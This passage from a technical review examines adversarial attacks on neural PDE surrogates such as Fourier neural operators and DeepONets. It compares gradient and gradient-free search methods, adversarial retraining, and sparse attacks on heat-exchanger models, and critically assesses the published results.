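A surrogate with a known flaw shows how they differ. For the Poisson equation $-u''=f$ on an interval of length one, with $u=0$ at both ends, a source $\sin(n\pi x)$ has the solution $\sin(n\pi x)/(n^2\pi^2)$. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right for the first four sine waves, or modes, and ignores all higher ones. If the clean input contains only those four modes, the error $e$ is zero, and so is the gradient $(DF-DG)^{\top}e$. A search that starts from $\delta=0$ therefore never moves and misses the flaw.

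A random start avoids this by including a little of every mode. The gradient then contains each mode $n\ge5$ in proportion to its current amplitude times $1/(n^2\pi^2)^2$. The factor is squared because the solver's response enters once through the error $e$ and once through the Jacobian. Each replacement step therefore multiplies the ratio of mode 5 to mode 6 by $(36/25)^2=2.07$, and after five steps the ratio has grown by a factor of about 38. The search thus settles on mode 5, the worst possible change for this surrogate.

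An additive step is slower because it keeps most of the old change. For example, a search might start at the edge of the budget with equal amounts of modes 5 and 6 and nothing else, and take steps of a tenth of the budget. The ratio between the two modes would be only 1.06 after one step and 1.34 after five. If the search treated the solver's output as constant, neither kind of step would make progress, because this surrogate doesn't respond to mode 5 and $DF^{\top}e$ is always zero.

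Real surrogates make some error on nearly every input, so a search for solver-referenced error can usually start from $\delta=0$, as Sun's searches do. A search for output change must start from a nonzero $\delta$, because the output change at $\delta=0$ is zero for every surrogate.

In the Poisson example, the gradient gives the most weight to the same kinds of input change throughout the search. In a nonlinear problem, those kinds of change depend on the current input, so a replacement step, which jumps a long way, may land on an input with a much smaller error than the one it left. This did little harm on Burgers' equation, where Sun's replacement search reached the edge of the budget and found a large error within a few steps. Additive searches took longer and, in a few settings, ended with slightly larger errors. Replacement also worked better on Darcy flow, where it means choosing all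 the cells to flip afresh at each step. On Navier–Stokes, additive steps found much larger errors than replacement did.

To find out why, Sun took the final changes from a replacement search and an additive search and measured the error at points between them along the edge of the budget. On Burgers, the two searches ended with errors of 7.07 and 6.34, and the error in between never fell below 6.17. Apparently, many different changes are almost equally bad, so a search that jumps around still finds one of them. On Navier–Stokes, in a test on three inputs, the replacement search ended at 85 and the additive search at 255. Only one of nine points on the path came within 5% of the higher value. After each search first reached the edge of the budget, the error rose by another 43 on average in the additive search but fell by 51 in the replacement search. The worst changes seem to occupy a narrow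 region that a search has to approach gradually. A second test, on two inputs, showed the same pattern, but five inputs in total are weak evidence. Someone attacking a surrogate for a new equation should try both kinds of step.

### The first study of Fourier neural operators

Adesoji and Chen presented their study at an ICLR workshop in 2022. They used the three benchmark equations of Li and colleagues, trained on 1,024 samples, and attacked 100 test samples using PGD with pointwise budgets from 0.01 to 5. They ran each search from 10 random starts, with 10 steps per start. Each step was a tenth of the budget, so a search starting from zero could reach the limit at a grid point only if the gradient there kept the same sign for all 10 steps. Random starts ease this restriction, but the search was still light compared with the 50 or 100 steps that Sun used later.

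The bigger difficulty is getting a reference solution. For Burgers and Darcy flow, the solver needed an input on a fine grid, while the FNO worked on a coarse grid that kept every eighth point. A changed input existed only on the coarse grid, so the solver couldn't run on it. Adesoji and Chen therefore generated random fields on the fine grid, 5,000 for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy flow, and chose the field $b$ that was closest to the changed input on the coarse grid. They treated the solver's solution for $b$ as the correct answer for the changed input.

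The error they measured then has two parts:

$$F(x+\delta)-G(b)=\big[F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)\big]+\big[G(x+\delta)-G(b)\big]$$

Only the first part is the surrogate's mistake. The second is the difference between the correct solutions for two different inputs, and it would remain even if the surrogate were perfect. It probably grows with the budget, because a smooth random field can't closely match an input in which every grid value has moved independently by up to $\varepsilon$. Adesoji and Chen acknowledge that the changed input "can be very different" from the nearest field, and that 10,000 Darcy fields may be too few for an accurate match. If the largest budgets applied to unscaled Darcy coefficients, a budget of 5 would allow a coefficient of 3 to fall to −2, but no random field contains a negative permeability. The two parts can also partly cancel, so the reported error isn't an upper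 limit on the surrogate's mistake.

Looking up the nearest field also gives no derivative of the solver, so the gradient treats the reference as constant, with the risks described above. The procedure includes retraining the FNO on the nearest fields, so the results may not apply to a surrogate trained in the usual way.

Adesoji and Chen found that the mean squared error grew roughly with the square of the budget for Burgers and Darcy flow, and they took this as a sign that FNOs may be too sensitive. But if the correct solution moves away from the reference in proportion to the budget, a perfect surrogate's prediction would too, and its mean squared error against that reference would also grow with the square of the budget.

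For Navier–Stokes, they ran the solver on the changed inputs, so this is the study's only result that measures the surrogate's error against the solver's output for those inputs. The paper describes the result inconsistently, so it isn't a safe source for a Navier–Stokes growth rate. According to the results section, the error grew more slowly than the budget, and the surrogate resisted changes better than in the other two problems. According to the conclusion, the growth "seemed cubic", and the abstract lists Navier–Stokes as a case in which robustness degrades rapidly.

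The study showed how to adapt PGD from images to PDE surrogates, but few researchers followed it up. Four years later, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) still described earlier work on the robustness of neural operators as limited, and named only this study and one proposal for a more robust architecture.

### What stronger searches found

Sun's searches ran the solver and its gradient at every changed input, so all the reported errors are relative to the solver's solution for that input. For all three equations, the increase in error $\Delta L$ approximately followed a power law in the budget $b$, $\Delta L\approx C\,b^{a}$, with the constants $C$ and $a$ fitted to each problem.

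A power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 is roughly what one would expect. If the surrogate and the solver both respond linearly to a small change, and $e_0$ is the error at the clean input, the squared error increases by

$$2\,e_0^{\top}(DF-DG)\,\delta+\lVert(DF-DG)\,\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows in proportion to the budget and the second with its square, so the exponent should start near 1 and rise toward 2. The Burgers results fit this well. Doubling the budget from 0.125 to 0.25 multiplied the increase by 2.4, an exponent of about 1.3, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1 multiplied the increase by 3.6, an exponent of about 1.8.

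On Navier–Stokes, the growth slowed instead. Averaged over 20 inputs, the mean squared error rose by 0.20, 0.49, 1.13 and 1.60 at budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64. The exponent is about 1.3 for the first doubling but 0.5 for the last. The error may be approaching a ceiling, since two flows can differ only so much. Or the search may have missed larger errors, since the variant that ignored part of the gradient found slightly larger ones at the largest budget. Either way, it would be unwise to extrapolate from tests at small budgets to large ones.

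For a small budget $\varepsilon$ on the L2 norm, the first term in the formula is at most $2\varepsilon\lVert(DF-DG)^{\top}e_0\rVert$, which can be computed with a single gradient at the clean input. On Burgers, Sun found that this bound had a correlation of 0.997, on logarithmic scales, with the increase that a full search achieved at a budget of 0.005, but only 0.60 at a budget of 0.4. On Navier–Stokes, the correlation fell from 0.90 at the smallest budget to 0.63 at the largest. When the budget is small, someone with thousands of test inputs could therefore compute one gradient for each and run full searches only from those with the largest bounds.

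The surrogate's sensitivity alone is a worse predictor of the increase in error. On Burgers' equation, the largest response of its output to a small input change had almost no correlation with that increase, or a weak negative one. The surrogate may respond strongly because the true solution does too.

#### The worst changes are often jagged

To explain why the strongest searches produced jagged changes on Burgers and Navier–Stokes, Sun examined the Jacobians of the Burgers surrogates. At a viscosity of 0.01, the changes that most affected the FNO were very smooth, with at least half their energy in the first two waves, and the same was true of the solver. The changes that most affected the difference between the FNO and the solver were far more jagged. The strongest of these reached half its energy only at wave 80, and each of the next three only beyond wave 230.

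The FNO's design probably contributes to these failures. Its Fourier layers keep only the lowest frequencies, so fine detail in the input can pass only through the pointwise transformations. The training data are also smooth, so they contain few examples of how the solver treats such detail.

However, jagged changes aren't always the most harmful. At a viscosity of 0.01, the error responded weakly to them. A small change to the input would alter the error by at most 0.037 times its size, but could alter the solution itself by about 1.4 times its size. At a viscosity of 0.001, where the surrogate was much less accurate, the error could change by up to 0.87 times the size of the input change, and three of the four most harmful changes had at least half their energy in the first few waves. A search confined to smooth changes could therefore still find large errors at this lower viscosity. These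 figures are averages over only five inputs.

#### The Navier–Stokes example

The largest errors, relative to the size of the solution, came from Navier–Stokes. In the example from the opening section, the solver-referenced error rose from 34.8 to 263.9, a factor of 7.6. Both numbers are plain L2 norms over a final field of 256 × 256 values, so dividing by 256 gives root-mean-square errors of 0.14 and 1.03. The field's vorticity values are typically around one, so after the attack the surrogate's error was about as large as the field itself. Interpreted the same way, the budget of 32 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.125 in the starting vorticity.

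This input was not unusual, as the average error after the attack on 20 inputs with the same budget was 276.8. The flow is chaotic at this viscosity ($10^{-5}$), so an error measured against a fixed reference would also have included the natural divergence of two flows.

### Retraining on the failures

Once a search has found inputs on which a surrogate fails, the surrogate can be trained on them. Sun did this in a loop. In each round, Sun attacked the current surrogate, ran the solver on the changed inputs to get correct solutions, and updated the surrogate on these pairs. The training batches contained only attacked inputs.

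On Burgers, this made the surrogate harder to attack. Over 25 inputs, the average increase in error under attack fell from 0.0092 to 0.0031. Part of the improvement could have come from the extra training data alone, so Sun also trained on randomly changed inputs, again with new solver solutions. This reduced the increase only to 0.0080.

When Sun changed the inputs at random but trained on the solver's solutions for the clean inputs, the increase under attack rose to 0.043, almost five times that of the original surrogate. The error on ordinary test inputs also rose, from 1.8% to 12.9%. Keeping the clean input's label is normal in image classification, but here it trains the surrogate to ignore changes that alter the solution. On Darcy flow, the same method did no such damage and even lowered the increase under attack. The random changes there flipped at most 5% of the cells, which may have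 altered the correct solutions too little to matter.

Training on attacked inputs can make a surrogate worse on ordinary ones. For Darcy flow, Sun gave each method the same training time, about 24 minutes. Training on attacked inputs raised the error on ordinary test inputs from 2.3% to 4.0%, but lowered the average error on 50 sets of unfamiliar coefficient fields, such as tiles and rectangles, from 9.1% to 5.2%. Sun suggests that a network of limited size has to trade accuracy on familiar inputs for accuracy on unfamiliar ones, but didn't test this by varying the size. Mixing clean inputs into the training batches might reduce the error on ordinary inputs.

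On Burgers, training on attacked inputs reduced the error on ordinary test inputs from 1.8% to 0.46%. Training on random changes with new solver solutions reduced it to 0.16% in the same 7.4 hours, because each round is much faster without a search. The surrogate trained on random changes also had the lower error under attacks that started from ordinary inputs. When the attacks started from unfamiliar inputs, the surrogate trained on attacked inputs had about a third of the other's mean squared error. So if a surrogate will only receive inputs like its training data, random changes with correct solutions may be the better choice, and they need no solver gradient.

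| Burgers, mean squared error × 10⁻⁶ | Original surrogate | Trained on attacked inputs | Trained on random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, before attack | 102 | 6.5 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary inputs, after the worst attack | 273 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, before attack | 894 | 138 | 398 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, after the worst attack | 1,458 | 272 | 770 |

Retraining also didn't remove every weakness. As training went on, the changes the search found became more jagged, so the surrogate had improved on smoother changes but still failed on finer detail. Sun didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

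The evidence for Navier–Stokes is much weaker because the computation takes so long. Sun estimates that one pass through the 1,150 training samples would take 21 hours on a single GPU, and 500 passes would take 446 days. The experiment stopped after six rounds. On 482 sets of new random starting fields, the average error fell in 366 and rose in 116. Most of the increases were in 80 sets whose values all lay between −1.5 and −1.0, where only two sets improved. Sun's headline count of 364 improvements in 402 sets leaves these 80 out. The comparison also measures accuracy on new inputs rather than resistance to attack, and it includes no other training method, so it can't show whether the adversarial search was worth the extra computation.

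## Searching without gradients

Sun's most reliable searches needed the derivatives of both the surrogate and the solver. A black-box search works without derivatives by trying some inputs, recording the error at each one, and using those errors to choose which inputs to try next.

### When gradients are missing or misleading

The simplest case is a closed model, where a company lets others send inputs to its surrogate but keeps the weights secret. If the input is short, an attacker can still estimate a gradient by nudging each value in turn. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four heat-exchanger surrogates that each took 102 input values and needed about 2 milliseconds per prediction. Estimating one gradient would take 103 predictions, or about 0.2 seconds. A large input field would require far more predictions,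 and rounding in the returned values could make the estimate inaccurate.

The solver is more often the obstacle to gradient-based search, because many engineering solvers are commercial programs that users can't differentiate. The Burgers and Darcy experiments showed that omitting the solver's gradient from a gradient-based search can cause the search to lower the error. A black-box search needs only the solver's output, so it can maximize the solver-referenced error with any solver that runs fast enough.

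Gradients are also poorly suited to discrete choices. The heat exchanger's 102 inputs are the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and 100 values of the heat flux along the wall, and the attacker may replace $k$ of them. There are 171,700 ways to choose three inputs and about 21 trillion ways to choose ten. The attacker can use a gradient to rank the inputs by the effect of a small change to each, but the best set for large changes may be different because the inputs interact.

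Recurrent networks are a less clear case. One of the four surrogates, S-DeepONet, reads the heat-flux values in sequence with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates an internal state at each value. The gradient for the first value has to pass back through 99 later updates. If each update shrank it by 10%, only 0.003% would be left. The gradient would still be correct, because the surrogate would respond very little to a small change in that value. It would mislead the search only if a large change had much more effect than a small one suggests.

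### Differential evolution

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate inputs and improves it by combining them. Roy and colleagues adapted a method that others had used to fool image classifiers by changing a single pixel. They describe each candidate by $k$ pairs of numbers. The first number in each pair, once rounded, is the index of the input entry to replace, and the second is the entry's new value. The values are in standardized units, so 0 is the training mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For example, in the pair (0.3, −0.8), the first number rounds to 0, the index of the inlet velocity, and the second sets that velocity to 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, or 4.31 m/s.

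The search for one clean input then works as follows:

1. Draw $20\times 2k$ candidates, spread evenly over the range of each variable. This gives 40 candidates for $k=1$ and 400 for $k=10$.
2. Run the surrogate on each candidate and score it by the output change, relative to the size of the clean prediction.
3. For each candidate, make a trial by taking the best candidate so far and adding $F$ times the difference between two others chosen at random. The factor $F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
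4. Move any number that is out of range back to the nearest limit. New values must stay between −1 and 1.
5. Run the surrogate on the trial, which replaces the old candidate if its score is higher.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for up to 150 generations, or stop early once the best score no longer improves.
7. Keep the chosen entries and fine-tune their values with L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimizer.

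Suppose the best candidate is (0.3, −0.8), the other two are (98, 0.5) and (90, 0.1), and $F$ is 0.75. The trial is then (6.3, −0.5), which changes the fifth heat-flux value. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so their differences are large and the search makes big jumps. As the candidates gather around good solutions, the jumps shrink without anyone setting a step size.

The method treats entries with neighboring numbers as similar. This is reasonable along the wall, but entry 1 is the inlet temperature and entry 2 is a heat flux. Also, because step 1 spreads the 40 initial candidates for $k=1$ evenly, at most one of them can change the inlet velocity or temperature. Step 4 partly makes up for this, because trials that overshoot the lower limit end up at entry 0.

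For $k=1$, a plain scan is simpler than differential evolution. Trying 21 values for each of the 102 entries takes 2,142 surrogate calls, which may be fewer than differential evolution uses, and is very unlikely to miss a large failure. The same scan for $k=2$ would take 2.3 million calls, so differential evolution becomes useful for two or more entries.

### What the calls cost

With $40k$ candidates in each of 150 generations, one search makes about $6{,}000k$ surrogate calls, or 6,000 for one changed entry and 60,000 for ten. This is an upper limit, because most searches with up to five changed entries converged in 80 to 120 generations. Roy and colleagues report 30 seconds per search for one entry and five minutes for ten. All 4,960 searches took about 180 GPU-hours.

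These times are short because the search maximizes the output change, which doesn't require running the solver. Maximizing the solver-referenced error would take one solver run per trial. The training simulations for the heat exchanger took 45 to 90 minutes each on a 16-core processor, so searching for one changed entry in a single clean input would take 4,500 to 9,000 hours, or about six months to a year.

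The table compares this with two faster solvers from earlier sections, the airfoil program XFOIL and the Navier–Stokes solver of Li and colleagues. The last column shows the computing time for 200 runs, a typical number for the method described next.

| Time per solver run | 6,000 runs ($k=1$) | 60,000 runs ($k=10$) | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (XFOIL) | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
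| 2.2 seconds (Navier–Stokes) | 3.7 hours | 37 hours | 7 minutes |
| 45 to 90 minutes (heat exchanger) | 4,500 to 9,000 hours | 45,000 to 90,000 hours | 150 to 300 hours |

Parallel computing helps because all the trials in a generation can run at once. With 40 machines, the one-entry search on the heat exchanger would take 5 to 9 days. Adding more machines wouldn't make it faster, because the generations have to run one after another.

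A compromise that needs fewer solver runs is to search for the largest change in the surrogate's output and run the solver only on the final candidates. The solver can confirm that a failure is real, but the search may miss the worst failures because it also favors inputs that change the true solution a lot.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is designed for functions that take a long time to evaluate. It spends extra computation on choosing each trial so that it needs far fewer of them. Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization with Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling*, describe the method as a way to minimize a function. To find a surrogate's largest error, one would do the following:

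1. Run the surrogate and the solver on a few well-spread inputs and record the error at each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these errors. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted error $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for every untried input $x$.
3. Choose the next input with a rule that favors a high predicted error, a high uncertainty, or both.
4. Run the surrogate and the solver on that input, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

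The Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar errors. A common choice for the correlation between the errors at $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

where the length $\ell_i$ describes how far variable $i$ must move before the error changes much. The program estimates these lengths from the data. Near a tried input the uncertainty is small, and far from all of them the prediction falls back to an overall mean.

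The simplest rule for step 3 is to pick the input with the largest $\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$, where a larger $\kappa$ makes the search more exploratory. Expected improvement, the most popular rule, is the average amount by which the model expects an input's error to exceed the largest error so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose the largest error so far is 10%. The model predicts an error of 9% for input A, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and 6% for input B, with an uncertainty of 5 points. The expected improvement is 0.08 points for A and 0.60 for B. The first rule, with $\kappa=1$, gives 10 for A and 11 for B, so both rules choose B even though its predicted error is lower.

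Blanchard and Sapsis note that Bayesian optimization rarely uses more than a few dozen or perhaps a few hundred evaluations. Fitting the model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of evaluations, which is negligible if each solver run takes an hour but not if it takes a millisecond. The number of variables also matters. Two hundred trials can cover a space of three variables fairly well, but with 1,024 variables almost every untried input is far from all the tried ones, so the model has little nearby data on which to base a prediction.

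#### Reducing a field to a few variables

A modal parametrization makes a field practical to search without gradients by describing it with the amplitudes of a few fixed patterns. These patterns can be waves, such as the ten sine waves that Huang and colleagues used for the Helmholtz equation, or they can come from a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most.

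The number of patterns a field needs depends on the problem. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* reports how many components account for 90% of the variance in the training inputs: one for the heat exchanger, 19 for a version of the Navier–Stokes benchmark and 187 for Darcy flow. Bayesian optimization would therefore suit the heat exchanger, might struggle with Navier–Stokes and is a poor choice for Darcy flow.

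The heat exchanger is so simple because every heat-flux profile in its data is half a sine wave, fully described by its peak. All 102 inputs therefore depend only on the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the peak heat flux. A search over these three variables could find operating conditions where the surrogate is inaccurate, but it could not produce a single corrupted heat-flux value. To search for such corruptions, one could keep the clean input fixed except for one heat-flux value on the wall, and vary its position and new value. This search has only two variables, but the Gaussian process will work well only if the error varies smoothly with position.

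#### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have used Bayesian optimization to maximize the error of a neural PDE surrogate. Blanchard and Sapsis come close with a search for the starting states that lead to extreme events. They multiply the uncertainty in the selection rule by a weight, which for a maximum gives

$$\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p_\mu(\mu(x))}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the input in ordinary use, and $p_\mu$ is the density of the predicted values across all inputs. The weight is large for inputs that are fairly likely to occur but have an unusual predicted value, which is true of rare surrogate failures.

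They tested the weighted rules on six standard functions, repeating each search 100 times from different starting points. The weighted rules found the minimum faster on every function except one, whose lowest values aren't extreme compared with its other values. They then applied the method to a system of three equations that mostly behaves regularly but sometimes produces a sudden burst. The search varied two principal components and stayed within four standard deviations of the mean to avoid unrealistic starting states. The best rule predicted a burst of about 0.98, close to the observed height of about 0.95. Adapting this to surrogates would mean replacing the height of the burst with the solver-referenced error.

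Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, maximizes the difference between a network and the true function, though not for PDEs. The method trains the network, uses a derivative-free global optimizer to find the input with the largest error, adds that input to the training data and repeats. The optimizer, called DIRECT, divides the range of inputs into ever smaller boxes and evaluates the error at the center of each. If neither the network nor the true function can change faster than some fixed rate, DIRECT eventually comes as close as desired to the largest error. This can take a very long time, because the number of boxes needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten points along each variable has 1,000 points for three variables and 10 billion for ten.

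### CMA-ES and random search

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a normal distribution. After each generation, it moves the distribution's center toward the better candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to them, so it can learn that two variables should move together. It needs only a few candidates per generation, and their number grows slowly with the number of variables $N$. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses $4+3\ln N$ candidates, rounded down, which gives 17 for 102 variables.

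CMA-ES stores the shape of the cloud in an $N\times N$ matrix, which has about a million entries for a Burgers input with 1,024 grid values. A simpler variant stores only the diagonal. Tajima and Ono used it to search over 150,528 variables in attacks on image classifiers. For PDEs, however, a diagonal matrix can't represent links between neighboring grid points, so the candidates are always jagged. Full CMA-ES on the amplitudes of a few dozen waves works better for finding smooth changes. Tajima and Ono also warn that CMA-ES searches fairly locally and can settle on a poor solution, so it should be run from several starting points.

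Random search just draws inputs within the budget and keeps the worst. It works well with a few variables and badly with many, as a simple model in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* illustrates. Suppose each of $D$ variables adds between $-c$ and $c$ to the error. The worst case is then $Dc$ above the mean, when all the variables are at their worst limits. But random contributions mostly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of only $c\sqrt{D/3}$, and the largest of $n$ random draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The worst case exceeds the mean by

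$$\sqrt{\frac{3D}{2\ln n}}$$

times as much as the best random draw does. For 32 variables, the ratio is 3.0 with 200 draws and 2.6 with 1,000, so five times as many draws help very little. For 1,024 variables and 10,000 draws, it is about 13.

The model is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the same paper's experiments, which varied 32 hardware settings. In 24 trained models, a combination of search methods found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as large as uniform random draws did with the same number of evaluations. Draws restricted to the corners, where every variable is at one of its limits, came within 10% of the combined search in eight of the 24 models. For the heat exchanger's three operating variables, testing all eight corners would take only 6 to 12 hours of solver time and would be a sensible first check.

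### Does differential evolution beat PGD?

Roy and colleagues compared differential evolution with PGD on all four surrogates. Besides S-DeepONet, these were POD-DeepONet, which combines fixed patterns extracted from the training solutions, and NOMAD and MIMONet, which process the inputs with ordinary feedforward layers. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the output by more than 30% relative to the clean prediction. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of differential evolution, then that of PGD, both in percent.

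| | 1 entry | 3 entries | 5 entries | 10 entries | PGD time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 34 / 6 | 34 / 0 | 34 / 6 | 34 / 6 | 4 s |
| S-DeepONet | 26 / 8 | 94 / 6 | 100 / 22 | 100 / 44 | 52 s |
| MIMONet | 12 / 0 | 16 / 10 | 30 / 10 | 36 / 36 | 4 s |
| NOMAD | 12 / 16 | 22 / 30 | 50 / 44 | 66 / 82 | 5 s |

Differential evolution did far better than PGD on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, but PGD did better on NOMAD in three of four cases. All the rates are even percentages, which suggests a sample of 50 inputs. If so, the 66% and 82% on NOMAD correspond to 33 and 41 inputs, and chance could explain part of the gap.

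The paper attributes PGD's failures to poor gradients in POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, but the test was probably unfair to PGD. PGD took 100 steps of 0.01, so it could move an entry by at most 1.0, while differential evolution could set an entry to any value between −1 and 1 at once. The inlet velocity ranges from about −2 to 1.9 in standardized units, so the best replacement could be almost 3 units from the clean value. Random restarts would help, but PGD seems to have had few. According to the paper, one gradient step takes about 50 milliseconds, so a single run of 100 steps would use all of the roughly 4 seconds per attack, unless several runs were processed together. Differential evolution took 30 seconds to five minutes, and its results also included the final fine-tuning.

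Roy and colleagues also don't explain how they limited PGD to $k$ entries, and the method could matter a lot. One option is to keep only the $k$ largest changes after every step. With steps of 0.01, this fixes the set of entries almost immediately. Once an entry has moved by 0.5, a new entry that has moved by 0.01 can't displace it, and the next projection resets the new entry to its clean value. A better method would rank the entries by gradient, try several sets, and optimize the values separately for each set.

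The POD-DeepONet results suggest that something went wrong with PGD. It changed the output by an average of 3.3% when it could alter one entry but only 1.8% when it could alter three, although a search allowed to alter more entries should never do worse. Random changes did better, averaging 4.9% for one entry and 11.5% for three. The published explanation is that the network selects patterns discretely, but in the network as described, the patterns are fixed and a feedforward network supplies their weights. Almost all of this surrogate's sensitivity comes from a single input, which should be immediately clear from the gradient. One possible cause is that the program multiplied the raw gradient by 0.01 instead of taking steps of fixed length. POD-DeepONet has the smallest gradients of the four surrogates, so such steps would have barely changed its inputs.

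Other measurements in the paper also suggest that the gradients were informative. For changes of one standard deviation, a linear approximation based on the gradient was accurate to within 8% for all four surrogates. On S-DeepONet, the heat-flux entries with the largest gradients were almost exactly those that differential evolution chose most often, with a correlation of 0.99. The standard GPU software had trouble computing gradients through S-DeepONet's GRU, which made each PGD attack more than ten times slower, but this software problem is not evidence that the gradients were uninformative.

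The hardware study, by the same group, used much better settings for PGD. It ran 30 steps, 15 of size 0.25 and 15 of size 0.08, on variables that ranged from −1 to 1, so the search could cross the range twice. For models trained on random hardware variations, PGD started near the center of the range was the strongest single method on Darcy flow, Navier–Stokes and the heat exchanger. It reached 97% to 100% of the largest error that any method found, while CMA-ES reached 73% to 90% after 1,200 evaluations. This comparison favored PGD in some ways, because all the variables were continuous and differential evolution stopped after only 12 generations, while it was still improving. For models trained without such variations, a simple search over corners often did best.

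Neither study gives a reason to avoid gradients when they are available. Differential evolution is useful because it works on closed models and needs no special handling to choose which entries to change. The methods also combine well. For example, differential evolution can choose the entries and PGD can refine their values.

### Choosing a method

The table is for searches that aim to maximize the surrogate's error relative to the solver. Its limits on the number of variables are rough. With three or fewer variables, it makes sense to test the corners of the search space first, whatever the method.

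| Gradients available | Time per solver run | Number of variables | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and solver | Up to a few minutes | Any | PGD with the full gradient, from several random starts |
| Surrogate and solver | Up to a few minutes | A choice of entries and their new values | Rank entries by gradient, then PGD on the values; differential evolution as a check |
| Surrogate only, or none | Up to a few seconds | A choice of up to about ten entries and their new values | Differential evolution, with the solver run at every trial |
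| Surrogate only, or none | Up to a few seconds | Up to about 100, all continuous | CMA-ES from several starts |
| Surrogate only, or none | Up to a few seconds | Thousands of grid values | CMA-ES on the amplitudes of a few dozen waves |
| Surrogate only, or none | Minutes to hours | Up to about ten | Bayesian optimization with 50 to 300 solver runs |
| Surrogate only, or none | Minutes to hours | More than about ten | Bayesian optimization on a few modes; separately, a search for output change with solver runs on the best candidates |

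## Sparse attacks on four surrogates of a heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues used their differential evolution search, described in the previous section, to attack four surrogates of a reactor heat exchanger. According to their abstract, changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raises the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The attacks changed the surrogates' outputs a great deal, but that does not necessarily make the new outputs wrong.

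### The experiment

The data come from 1,546 simulations in ANSYS Fluent, a commercial flow solver. The 102 inputs are again the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and 100 heat-flux values, which always form half a sine wave along the wall. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the same profile. The outputs are the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in total.

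Roy and colleagues trained the four surrogates on 1,236 simulations and tested them on the other 310. The mean test errors were 1.28% for NOMAD, 1.34% for MIMONet, 1.45% for S-DeepONet and 1.52% for POD-DeepONet. They attacked every model on all 310 test inputs, replacing 1, 3, 5 or 10 entries. New values were limited to one standard deviation, so velocities could range from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s, temperatures from 275.4 to 309.4 K and heat fluxes from 6,285 to 18,891 W/m². An attack again counted as successful if it changed the output by more than 30%.

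For comparison, they also tried 50 random changes to each test input, within the same limits. Each table cell gives the success rate of the search, then that of the random changes, both in percent.

| | 1 entry | 3 entries | 5 entries | 10 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 / 0.3 | 13.1 / 0.3 | 22.6 / 0.3 | 36.1 / 0.6 |
| NOMAD | 8.6 / 0.0 | 22.6 / 0.0 | 47.7 / 0.6 | 62.3 / 1.6 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 / 0.6 | 25.2 / 1.9 | 28.4 / 3.9 | 29.6 / 8.7 |
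| S-DeepONet | 17.1 / 0.3 | 94.5 / 1.0 | 100 / 3.9 | 100 / 8.7 |

The search's success rates varied little over five runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 2.8 percentage points. The number of test inputs is uncertain, because the paper reports 310 throughout but several of its confidence intervals are as wide as one would expect from only 75 to 150.

#### The z-score check

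Roy and colleagues also tested whether a simple monitor would detect the attacks. The monitor flags any output more than three standard deviations from the outputs on clean test inputs. Every successful attack that changed one entry went undetected. With three or more changed entries, at most 28% went undetected, and none of the attacks on S-DeepONet or NOMAD did.

Only the one-entry attacks are "completely undetectable by standard validation metrics", though the abstract describes all the attacks this way. The largest output change, 63%, came from an attack on S-DeepONet that changed at least three entries, so the monitor would have flagged it.

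#### Transfer between models

An attack made for one surrogate may also work on another. Attacks made for S-DeepONet succeeded on it 83% of the time but on the other models only 2% to 6% of the time. Attacks made for the other three models succeeded on a different model 6% to 36% of the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that combining several types of surrogate would be a good defence.

Apart from the S-DeepONet result, this evidence is weak. The attacks made for MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time on the model they were made for. Repeating a successful attack on the same model and input should always work, so the test must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The samples also seem to have been small, because the published percentages fit sample sizes of 8, 11, 17 and 47 attacks. Those are the numbers of successful three-entry attacks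 in the 50-input comparison with PGD, but the paper says it transferred one-entry attacks.

### Concentration and magnitude

To explain why the models differ, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly each input affects the output. The sensitivity $s_i$ is the size of the change in the whole output field per unit change in input $i$, for small changes. They summarize the 102 sensitivities with the effective perturbation dimension:

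$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of inputs that matter. It is 1 if only one input has any effect and 102 if all 102 matter equally. For a model with three inputs and sensitivities of 4, 1 and 1, it is $6^2/18=2$.

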